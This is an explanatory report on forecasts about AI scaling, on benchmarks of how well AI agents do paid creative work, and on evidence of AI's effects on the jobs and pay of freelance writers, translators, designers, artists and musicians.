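In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever predicted that "pre-training as we know it" would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. Two years later, developers are still pretraining on enormous collections of text. He gave no date, and the best estimates for when text will run out centre on 2028, so the forecast could still come true. The phrase "as we know it" also makes it hard to disprove, because Sutskever could reasonably claim to have been right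 if developers kept pretraining but switched mainly to synthetic text.

Ilya Sutskever made a clearer claim in November 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though now with big computers. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI, because models generalize much worse than people do. Nobody is known to have tested this. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would come around the middle of 2028.

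### Optimists who promised too much

Optimists have made poor forecasts too. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, reported that many researchers regarded the AI companies' claims as marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that systems that start to point to AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", according to Digital Journal's version of the story.

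As of early December 2026, Amodei's earliest date has almost passed. Models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but the best agents fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-CoWork, which is far from matching people at most intellectual work. Still, Amodei committed to little by saying "as early as", and his original essay, from October 2024, added that it might take much longer. Altman's phrase doesn't commit him to any date.

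Amodei was more specific in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, he said the 90 per cent figure was true at Anthropic and some of its customers. It was not true of the software industry as a whole, so the forecast failed on its most natural reading. This kind of mistake matters for creative workers because a company can automate much of its work years before the rest of its industry does.

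Altman and Amodei have made better forecasts when they claimed less. In the Bloomberg article, Altman predicted that the next giant breakthrough would be agents, programs that carry out a series of actions for a user. Agents did become one of the main advances of the next two years, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Amodei called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, but he wasn't certain and mentioned that developers could run out of data. Judging by OpenAI's loss chart, the scaling laws have held so far.

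Amodei also forecast that the cost of training a leading model would rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the coming years. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion on developing the Claude 5.5 family. The two figures may not be comparable, since developing a family of models involves more than one training run. If they roughly are, the cost rose a hundredfold in about two years and the forecast is on track, with one more tenfold increase to go, but only because of the rapid growth in spending that skeptics expect to end.

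### Who is qualified to judge

The question combines several fields, and few people are experts in more than one. Dettmers knows a great deal about number formats and GPUs, but his forecast that scaling has only one or two years left also depends on how much companies will spend. Ord's argument about the scaling curves depends more on mathematics than on experience building models, but neither helps much in predicting what a publisher will pay for a better translation. Marcus has studied how people learn and reason, which is relevant to what models lack. The Bank of England has more expertise in borrowing and investment, and it warned that AI financing was fragile without forecasting a collapse.

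Machine-learning researchers know best what current methods can't do, but they have a poor record of predicting how quickly that will change. AAAI's researchers admit this, recounting that over-promising led to several "winters" in which people lost faith in AI, after which the field learned to avoid speculating about the future. They add that as recently as 2020, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with statements in plain English. Their account and the AI100 panel's remark that few people foresaw the progress since 2021 are reasons not to put too much weight on the 76 per cent.

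The AI100 and AAAI panels are not fully independent. Michael Wooldridge chaired AI100 and sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, also on the AI100 panel, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. Sara Hooker, whose paper argues that scaling is dying slowly, sat on the AI100 panel too. Agreement between the two panels is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no people in common.

Professional forecasters are easier to grade because they usually give dates and ranges. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality training text to run out before 2026. In a later version of their study, they moved their median date to 2028, partly because of evidence that developers could use filtered web pages and train on the same data more than once. The original date was too early, but they published their assumptions, so other researchers could see what had changed.

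Both sides also have something to gain from being believed. Predictions of AGI help Altman and Amodei justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and electricity. Hooker and Sutskever run companies that can't outspend OpenAI, so they benefit if investors think new ideas matter more than size. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on criticizing language models. Even academics have an interest in the outcome, because few universities can afford to train a leading model. AAAI's researchers ask whether this is "only a temporary situation where scale will start to matter less".

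A forecast is more persuasive when it goes against the forecaster's interests. Sutskever's 2024 statement contradicted the approach that had made his reputation, but it also suited his new company. Amodei's admission that data could run out is a better example.

### What counts as scaling

A forecaster can defend a vague prediction against almost any result by changing what "scaling" means. When the press reported on Orion in November 2024, an OpenAI employee replied, in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, that scaling now had two dimensions, training and inference. By that definition, the success of reasoning models showed that scaling still worked. But a skeptic who used the word only for bigger pretraining runs could cite the same models as proof that scaling had ended and developers had needed something else.

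Skeptics have similar ways to avoid being proved wrong. In the AFP story, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI. Developers always change their data and methods when they train a larger model, so no success will ever come from scaling alone, and LeCun's statement could remain true even if human-level AI arrived. In 2025, Marcus argued that reasoning models vindicated the case for symbolic methods because the models write and run computer code. That is a reasonable point about how these systems work, but the code comes from the large neural networks he had criticized in 2022.

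Forecasts are easier to test when they are about a specific quantity. For example, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, which OpenAI could confirm or refute by publishing the compute figures.

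## How well AI does creative work, and whether scale improved it

Creative work has few measures that can test a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. On real freelance projects, many of them in design, video and audio, the best AI score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. On psychologists' tests of original thinking, researchers found no clear progress between 2023 and early 2025, and bigger models did not reliably beat smaller ones.

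### Why a good story is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning works well for programming because a computer can test the results cheaply. A short story has to be judged by a reader, who is slow, costs money and may disagree with the next reader.

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each piece of freelance work that an AI agent produced, and each judgement took about 11 minutes. If a developer used the same procedure to reward a million attempts, it would take 570,000 hours, a year's work for about 285 people.

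Judges also disagree. When Mazeika and colleagues showed people two AI versions of the same project and asked which was better, with ties allowed, the judges agreed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. They preferred opposite versions only 6 per cent of the time, so in most disagreements one judge called a tie and the other chose a version.

When readers disagree about which story is better, their judgments can still be used to reward a model, but it takes more readers to get a reliable reward. If each reader picks the better of two stories 60 per cent of the time, a majority of nine readers picks it 73 per cent of the time. More readers don't help when people want different things, and a model rewarded according to the majority's taste will learn to write for the majority.

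Developers could save money by having another AI do the judging. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization that helped create the index, tried this in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its AI judge opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3 per cent of older models' work, as human judges had, but it accepted far too much of the newer models' work. Human judges accepted 6.3 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3 and 18.8 per cent.

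People had rejected more than half of the work the AI judge accepted. A model trained on those verdicts would get most of its rewards for work no client would pay for. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured model and an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see how crude the model is, and AI agents are still unreliable at operating 3D software.

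AI feedback still has some value. The same judge put the models in nearly the right order, and work improved when a second agent criticized each draft and the first revised it. Developers may be able to reward the better of two drafts even when no program can check whether either is good enough. But ranking two story drafts from the same model is probably harder than ranking a strong model above a weak one.

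### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of how well AI does paid creative work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and human evaluations to AI developers, assembled 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000.

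An agent receives the brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The index excludes jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so it leaves out a lot of real creative work.

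In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. These were about six mostly cheap projects, together worth 1.2 per cent of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the AI deliverables they reviewed were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete, 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files, and 15 per cent were inconsistent. Some had several faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. Others made childish drawings out of simple shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

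Mazeika and colleagues describe the agents' few successes as predominantly creative, though they did not publish success rates for each kind of work. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, combined voice-overs with music, and produced advertisements and logos. They also did well on written reports and interactive charts. Creative work was therefore among the first kinds of work that agents could do, at least where the job was short and the client wanted a single sound or picture.

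The judges agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether a client would accept the work, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it looks, because almost everything failed. Two judges who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would agree just as often. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by rechecking every success. They expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

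### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

| Date | Best agent | Share of projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Other leading models were well behind, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent. The July score is slightly uncertain because, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6 per cent, still far above the previous record of 4.2 per cent.

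This is very fast progress, but the index can't show how much of it came from larger training runs. The test conditions changed too. By July, each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful GPU when it needed one, and the second agent that criticized its drafts. Fable 5 also had $150 per project because it was expensive to run, while the other models had $50. Even in the first round, GPT-5 succeeded on twice as many projects with typed commands as with a graphical desktop, though that was about four projects instead of two.

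The last jump is the hardest to attribute to size. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 per cent, and its successor more than doubled that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model writes up to 30 per cent faster, and Anthropic cut the price by a fifth. A much larger model would normally be slower and more expensive, so better training is the likelier explanation. This isn't certain, because prices also reflect business decisions.

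Some of the rise may reflect fewer technical faults rather than better taste. An agent that stops delivering corrupted files and truncated videos will score higher even if its designs look the same as before. Agents learn to run and test their own work when they write software, which should help them avoid these faults. Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2's ability to create animations, videos with sound and interactive 3D worlds by writing code. Better programming can therefore improve an agent's design work in a way that it can't improve its short stories.

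Neither Anthropic nor the Center for AI Safety breaks down the newer scores by type of work, but the center's July examples show what improved. Asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, Fable 5 produced a much better 3D model than earlier systems had, though a jeweller would reject its crude prongs. Its advertisement for a tree-care company had smoother animation that fitted the voice-over better, and its floor plan was more accurate. The center considered none of the three good enough to deliver to a client.

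In the July results, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. This also limits the argument that small gains in accuracy compound into much longer tasks, because if they did here, agents would have failed more often on the longer projects. Whether an agent can do an illustrator's or composer's work depends more on the kind of work than on the hours it takes. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

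Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, which includes graphic design, give a more cautious picture. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements. A poster that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a designer to redo it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

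### Tests of original thinking

A client's approval shows that work is competent, but not that it is original. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard psychological tests in February and March 2025. In one, the models list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. Software measures how far apart each pair of words is, so "cat, dog, hamster" scores badly and "cat, justice, turbine" scores well. In the other, the models suggest unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a tyre, and a scoring program rates their originality.

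The table gives average percentiles for six of the models. A score of 82 means the model did better than 82 per cent of people.

| Model | Ten different words | Unusual uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 23 | 72 |

OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, as creative, but it did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on both the unusual uses test and the word test. On unusual uses, it also scored slightly below a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Size seems to matter more on the word test, where the smallest models did poorly, but so did GPT-4o.

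The tests give conflicting results about which models are creative. Across the 14 models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5, so models that did well on one tended to do worse on the other. Even in people, tests of this kind are a limited guide to creativity. Haase and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which such tests had a correlation of only 0.27 with other measures of creativity.

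All 14 models beat the average person at finding unusual uses, but only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28 per cent, reached the level of the top tenth of people. If models were as varied as people, about 106 would have. A model that is always somewhat above average is useful to a client who needs a serviceable idea. But literary fiction and advertising campaigns often depend on an idea that nobody else had, the kind of idea the models were weakest at producing.

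Haase and colleagues conclude that creativity had not increased over the previous 18 to 24 months, but their evidence is weak. On the word test, GPT-4 reached the 83rd percentile in 2023 and GPT-4o only the 43rd in 2025, but these scores come from different models rather than repeated tests of one model. On unusual uses, the average originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 for the 2025 models. The rise just missed statistical significance in a comparison that used only five objects. The results show that any progress was uneven, but they don't show that it had stopped. They also predate the 2026 models.

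Users could gain more from rewording a prompt than from switching to the next model, without any extra hardware. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th to the 78th percentile on the word test when the prompt included the test's name. The newer Claude 3.7 was only four points better under the same conditions. On the second test, asking for creative uses instead of practical ones raised the average from 63 to 71.

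### Whether models all write alike

Even a model that can write a good story is a poor source of many stories if they all resemble each other. Haase and colleagues cite earlier research in which stories that people wrote with ChatGPT's help were more alike than stories people wrote alone. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models in general give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two groups.

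Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They recorded what each metaphor compared time to, analysed the answers in several other ways, and found that the answers did not fall into two groups. They also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two essays about Venice, even if written independently, will both mention canals and will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe. Much of the measured similarity comes from answers sharing a topic in this way, though Schaeffer and colleagues find that some remains.

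The two papers also disagree about the remedy. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that developers have to change how they train the models, because changing how people use them is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

If the remaining sameness in AI writing comes from training, more compute won't necessarily remove it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the likely continuation of a text, and larger models do this better. As long as users ask for stories in the ordinary way, this sameness gives some protection to writers with an unusual voice, but not to copywriters whose clients want text that sounds like everyone else's.

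### Training on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared AI writing with the work of expert human writers. Readers preferred the experts' writing, except when the model had been trained on one author's books, in which case they preferred the AI's.

The improvement came from fine-tuning, not from a larger model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, carefully chosen set of texts, and it needs very little hardware. Ten novels of 100,000 words each come to about 1.3 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Training on the novels ten times over would take about a millionth of the compute that Meta used to pretrain a model of the same size.

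Scale still played a part, because fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write fluent English. But once that model exists, a publisher or an individual can adapt it to a particular style without waiting for better chips. This makes the result more worrying for novelists than another rise in a general test score. Authors may also have a defence unrelated to hardware, because the method needs their books and copyright law may let them refuse.

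Imitating an author's style is easier than doing everything the author does. The model needs an existing body of work to learn from, and a convincing style does not guarantee a plot that holds together for 300 pages. Some writers already try a cruder form of imitation by just asking the AI for a style. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report about a fantasy novel that annoyed readers when it went on sale with a prompt still in the text that asked the AI to copy another writer.

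### An essay against AGI, mostly written by AI

Two posts by Tim Dettmers are examples of what AI models could already do with a person's help. In January 2026, a month after publishing *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers disclosed in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* that more than 95 per cent of the earlier post's text had come from an AI model. Dettmers had produced the new post the same way.

Dettmers began his essay on the limits of hardware by talking into a microphone while doing other things, and software transcribed the recording. A model turned the transcript into a blog post and then rewrote it in the style of his earlier writing. He edited the result and added short passages of his own, which he considers a small but very important part.

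A post like this takes Dettmers about an hour of talking, ten minutes of processing and two hours of reviewing and editing, whereas it used to take days. By his account, the model wrote about 95 per cent of the words, though his own work took up about 95 per cent of the time. The word count can mislead, because many of the model's sentences presumably rephrase things he had said aloud. He still supplied the argument, the examples and the judgement about what to keep.

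The method worked less well for grant proposals and email. Proposals have to follow a strict structure, so Dettmers first had an agent extract a sentence-by-sentence template from proposals he liked, then had it interview him to fill the template in. After that, a four-page proposal took about an hour and a half. He also spent more than 100 hours building a system to sort email and draft replies, but when he timed it against Gmail, it was slower because he still had to read and correct every draft.

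However large the next model is, people will still have to spend time reading and correcting its drafts, unless the drafts become good enough to send unread. That effort was clearly worth it for the essay, because the model, using tools already on sale in 2025, did work that an expert might otherwise have paid a ghostwriter to do.

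## What AI has done to creative workers' jobs and pay so far

The clearest losses so far come from AI systems that are several generations old. ChatGPT and the first popular image generators reached the public in 2022, and Google Translate was in wide use long before that. A hardware slowdown would not bring back the work these tools have replaced. The evidence of harm is strong for routine writing and translation and weaker for illustration and design. For music and screen work, the best-known figures are projections.

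### When a buyer switches

A client switches to AI when the money saved is worth more than the quality lost. Suppose an online shop pays a copywriter $50 for a product description that brings in $80. An AI version brings in $60 and costs $5, including an employee's time to check it. The shop gives up $20 to save $45, so it switches.

Now suppose a publisher pays a translator $10,000 for a novel that brings in $40,000. An AI translation costs $500 but brings in a quarter less, $30,000. The publisher keeps the translator, because switching would save $9,500 but lose $10,000 in revenue. The AI version is equally inferior in both cases, but much more money depends on the quality of the novel. Routine commissions therefore tend to go to AI first. The publisher's decision is close, though, and a slightly better model would reverse it.

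Better AI can help the people who do the work until clients start using AI instead of hiring them. *AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of an online freelance platform, calls this turning point an inflection point. It found that after ChatGPT's release, translators' work and earnings fell significantly, while web developers' rose. An illustrator who works faster with today's image tools could likewise lose commissions to a better version of those tools.

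### Freelance writing and design after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms show the effects of AI early because clients buy one task at a time. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* notes that employment contracts are slower to change, and that employees also attend meetings and deal with clients, which AI can't fully take over. But these platforms are a small part of the labour market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that they mostly leave out work done in teams, so findings from them may not apply elsewhere.

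The two best-known studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If writing jobs fall from 100 to 60 while data-entry jobs fall from 100 to 90, writing has fallen by a third relative to data entry. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less, relative to those in less affected occupations. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, designers, image editors and artists had 2.1 per cent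 fewer jobs and also earned 5.2 per cent less. The losses grew over the following months. They also appeared when the researchers compared each group with its own results in the same months a year earlier, so seasonal demand is unlikely to explain them.

The 2 per cent figure probably understates the fall in writing jobs. Most freelancers start no job in a given month, and the researchers transformed their data to handle the zeros, so the estimates are not true percentages. In their more detailed results, a writer's chance of starting any job in a month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work had 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these imply a fall of roughly 14 per cent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

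Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand more directly by counting the jobs clients advertised. They collected 1.4 million posts from a large, unnamed platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023. Their comparison group was data entry, audio services and video services, which they judged less exposed to AI. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing jobs had fallen 30 per cent relative to that group. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design fell 18 per cent and those for 3D modelling fell 16 per cent.

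The result for graphic design is less secure than the one for writing. Demirci and colleagues based their estimates on weekly figures for each country, so a country with few posts can influence the result as much as one with many. In their paper's figures for all posts, writing's share fell from 10.0 to 7.9 per cent while the comparison group's rose from 12.4 to 13.6, a fall of just under 30 per cent relative to that group. Graphic design's share rose from 22.2 to 24.3 per cent while the comparison group's rose from 12.2 to 13.5, a relative fall of only 1 per cent. Demand for designers may have dropped in many countries, but total design work on the platform kept up with the comparison group.

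The comparison group has a weakness too. Posts for video services held up better than most, and their share of all posts rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. If they held up for reasons unrelated to AI, the comparison would overstate the damage AI did to other work.

Fewer job posts also hurt freelancers whose clients don't use AI. The later journal version, *Who is AI replacing?*, shows that competition among freelancers increased as posts became scarcer. A copywriter may have to cut prices even for a client who would never accept AI text, because more copywriters are now bidding for the same job.

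Both studies end within eight months of ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model then, so these losses happened without the reasoning models and agents that came later.

### Whether the best workers are safer

Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with higher past earnings, better ratings or higher hourly rates lost at least as much work as others, and possibly more. They had checked whether these freelancers lost less, which might be expected if routine work goes first.

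One possible reason is that weaker freelancers used AI to improve their work, while the best ones kept charging higher prices. Another is that the study included only profiles still active in April 2023, so anyone who had already left Upwork was missing. If mostly weaker freelancers left, the study would have missed some of the worst losses among them.

Even a top-rated freelancer may spend much of the week on blog posts and product descriptions, and AI can take those jobs however good the writer is. A worker's protection comes from having clients who need demanding work, and talent alone does not guarantee such clients.

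The length of a job seems to matter. Teutloff and colleagues studied more than 3 million freelance job posts from about a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*. Demand for writing and translation fell, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that short jobs had the sharpest declines. The stakes are usually lower in a short job, and a client can check the AI's version in minutes.

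### Freelance demand since 2023

Newer data show that demand for freelance writing kept falling. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job posts on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. The table uses the paper's figures to show what happened in the following year.

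| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

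Content writing lost almost a third of its share in one year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Graphic design barely changed, which fits the weaker reading of the earlier results. Illustrators did worse than graphic designers, perhaps because a client can use a generated picture as it is, whereas a brochure or presentation still needs someone to combine text, pictures and branding.

These are shares of a changing total, so a type of work can gain share while its number of posts falls. There is also no comparison group, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with AI. Still, Chin and colleagues found a broader pattern in 43 of 63 types of work, which either were relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or were relatively uncommon in ChatGPT and gained share. The other 20 went against the pattern, so direct replacement explains only part of the change.

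Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if the public believes AI creates work for freelancers. Their finding about content writing is more persuasive because it goes against their employers' interests.

### Translators

Translators had to compete with machines years before other creative workers did. Timothy Lee recounts in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that Google first used the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017.

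Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used the app more. Writing for Convoco, they estimated that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they would otherwise have expected. Most of these jobs were never created, so a count of layoffs would miss them. The translation industry had grown from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, so an industry can expand without creating as many jobs for the people who used to do its work.

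More recently, slower growth has turned into decline. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is down almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their pay has slipped. The article argues that inferior tools often start by reducing the demand for new work and its perceived value, rather than replacing specialists immediately. A translator may still have clients but earn less for correcting a machine's draft than for a full translation.

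The losses are not universal. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, published in The Brussels Times, reports on a survey of 114 members of Belgium's professional federation for translators. Just over a third had lower turnover in 2024 than in 2023, just under a third had higher turnover, and the rest had about the same. The federation blamed AI for only part of the declines, and 85 per cent of the translators used AI themselves.

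### Marketing and design jobs at companies

Goldman Sachs has found signs of harm in ordinary employment too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. An earlier Goldman analysis of more than 800 occupations, covered in City AM's *Goldman*, found that advertising was among the industries whose employment had fallen furthest below its historical trend. The pressure was strongest on entry-level workers.

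Goldman does not say how many designers or marketers have lost work. Its best-known figure, which covers all occupations, is that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In June 2026, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, more than twice as many. The estimates differ partly because the first counts only announced layoffs that companies blamed on AI. It leaves out the job lost when an agency doesn't replace a designer who leaves, and the work lost when a magazine stops commissioning a freelance illustrator.

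Companies can also blame AI for cuts that have other causes. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, argued in April 2026 that even when AI isn't replacing jobs, spending on AI is taking the money for them. A company might lay off part of its design department to pay for AI projects unrelated to design.

Announced job cuts attributed to AI vary too much from month to month to show a trend. Challenger's firm counted 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Even in bad months, the effect on the whole economy is small, partly because creative occupations employ relatively few people. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market?* lists graphic designers among the workers AI has already displaced to some extent, but notes that such groups are a relatively small part of the labour market. National unemployment could therefore stay low even if illustrators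 or copywriters lost much of their income.

### What artists and novelists report

Surveys can reach self-employed people whom layoff counts miss, but they often mix losses that have already happened with fears about the future. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published in November 2025, 39 per cent of the published novelists surveyed said AI had already reduced their income, but 85 per cent expected it to do so in future, and 51 per cent thought it likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely.

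According to The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work*, the survey covered 258 authors and 74 people in the publishing industry, so the 39 per cent is about 100 authors. They judged for themselves whether AI was the cause.

The university's example of lost income is income from the other work that novelists do to support their writing. A novelist who earns £8,000 a year from books and £20,000 from copywriting would lose 36 per cent of their income if AI replaced half of the copywriting, even if nobody bought an AI novel. Novelists can therefore be in financial trouble long before AI can write a good novel.

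Visual artists report more widespread harm. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 and checked the portfolios or other credentials of most of them. Fifty-four per cent said AI had reduced their income, while 43 per cent reported no effect. Sixty-one per cent said it had disrupted their employment or business, and 57 per cent said it had weakened their negotiating power. A third said clients or employers now expected work sooner.

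The researchers warn that people with strong or negative views of generative AI may have been more likely to answer. They recruited mostly through social media and artists' networks, and 99 per cent of respondents disliked the technology. If artists who had lost income were twice as likely to respond as other artists, the true share who lost income would be 37 per cent, not the 54 per cent found in the survey. That is still a large share, but the survey can't establish the real figure.

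The artists' comments fit the idea that clients switch to AI when quality matters less to them. One illustrator said that publishers firmly discouraged AI while advertisers were less strict. Others said that customers at conventions and buyers of private commissions often wanted human work and rejected AI. An illustrator and printer had gained customers because AI pictures had spread. Artists can still sell to people who care who made the picture, but that market may be too small to replace the commercial work.

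### Music, film and television

The most widely quoted figures for music and screen work are projections. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that by 2028, AI will put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk. CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for composers, writers and other creators, commissioned the study from the consultancy PMP Strategy.

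The projected risk varies widely by occupation. Translators who work on dubbing and subtitles have 56 per cent of their revenue at risk, while screenwriters and directors could lose 15 to 20 per cent. The study also projects that AI music will account for about 60 per cent of music libraries' revenue but only 20 per cent of streaming platforms'. Music libraries license ready-made tracks, for example as background music for videos, and clients may not care who plays them. Stock photography is similar, but the freelance studies don't measure it because its customers license existing pictures instead of commissioning new ones.

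PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) measures musicians' 24 per cent loss against a 2028 in which generative AI doesn't exist, not against what they earn now. If their revenue would otherwise have grown by 20 per cent, a 24 per cent loss would leave it about 9 per cent below its starting level (1.20 × 0.76 = 0.91).

The forecast rests on market data, comparisons with similar markets and interviews with people in the industry, including creators and royalty societies. The interviewees know the business well, but many also want stronger legal protection, and CISAC used the results to argue for it. Nobody can check the forecast until 2028. Demand for video and animation on Upwork held up well to mid-2026, but this is only weak evidence about the forecast because that work is mostly editing and production, not screenwriting or composing.

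### Work that has grown

AI has also created work for some creative freelancers. Clients on Upwork now ask for AI-generated video combined with editing and motion graphics, or for someone to improve AI output. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects of the same type posted in the same month.

The higher budgets don't mean much higher hourly pay. On hourly contracts, clients offered rates only about 1.5 per cent higher for AI-related work, after the same adjustment. Freelancers who got these contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. AI projects seem to pay more mainly because they are bigger, which still helps freelancers who struggle to find enough work.

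Freelancers who combine skills may benefit most. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cites Upwork data showing that freelancers who use coding for at least a quarter of their work earned 11 per cent more for the same jobs than when ChatGPT came out. Upwork also saw rising demand for generalists who can use AI both to code and to design. A web designer could become such a generalist fairly easily, but a literary translator would have to learn a different trade.

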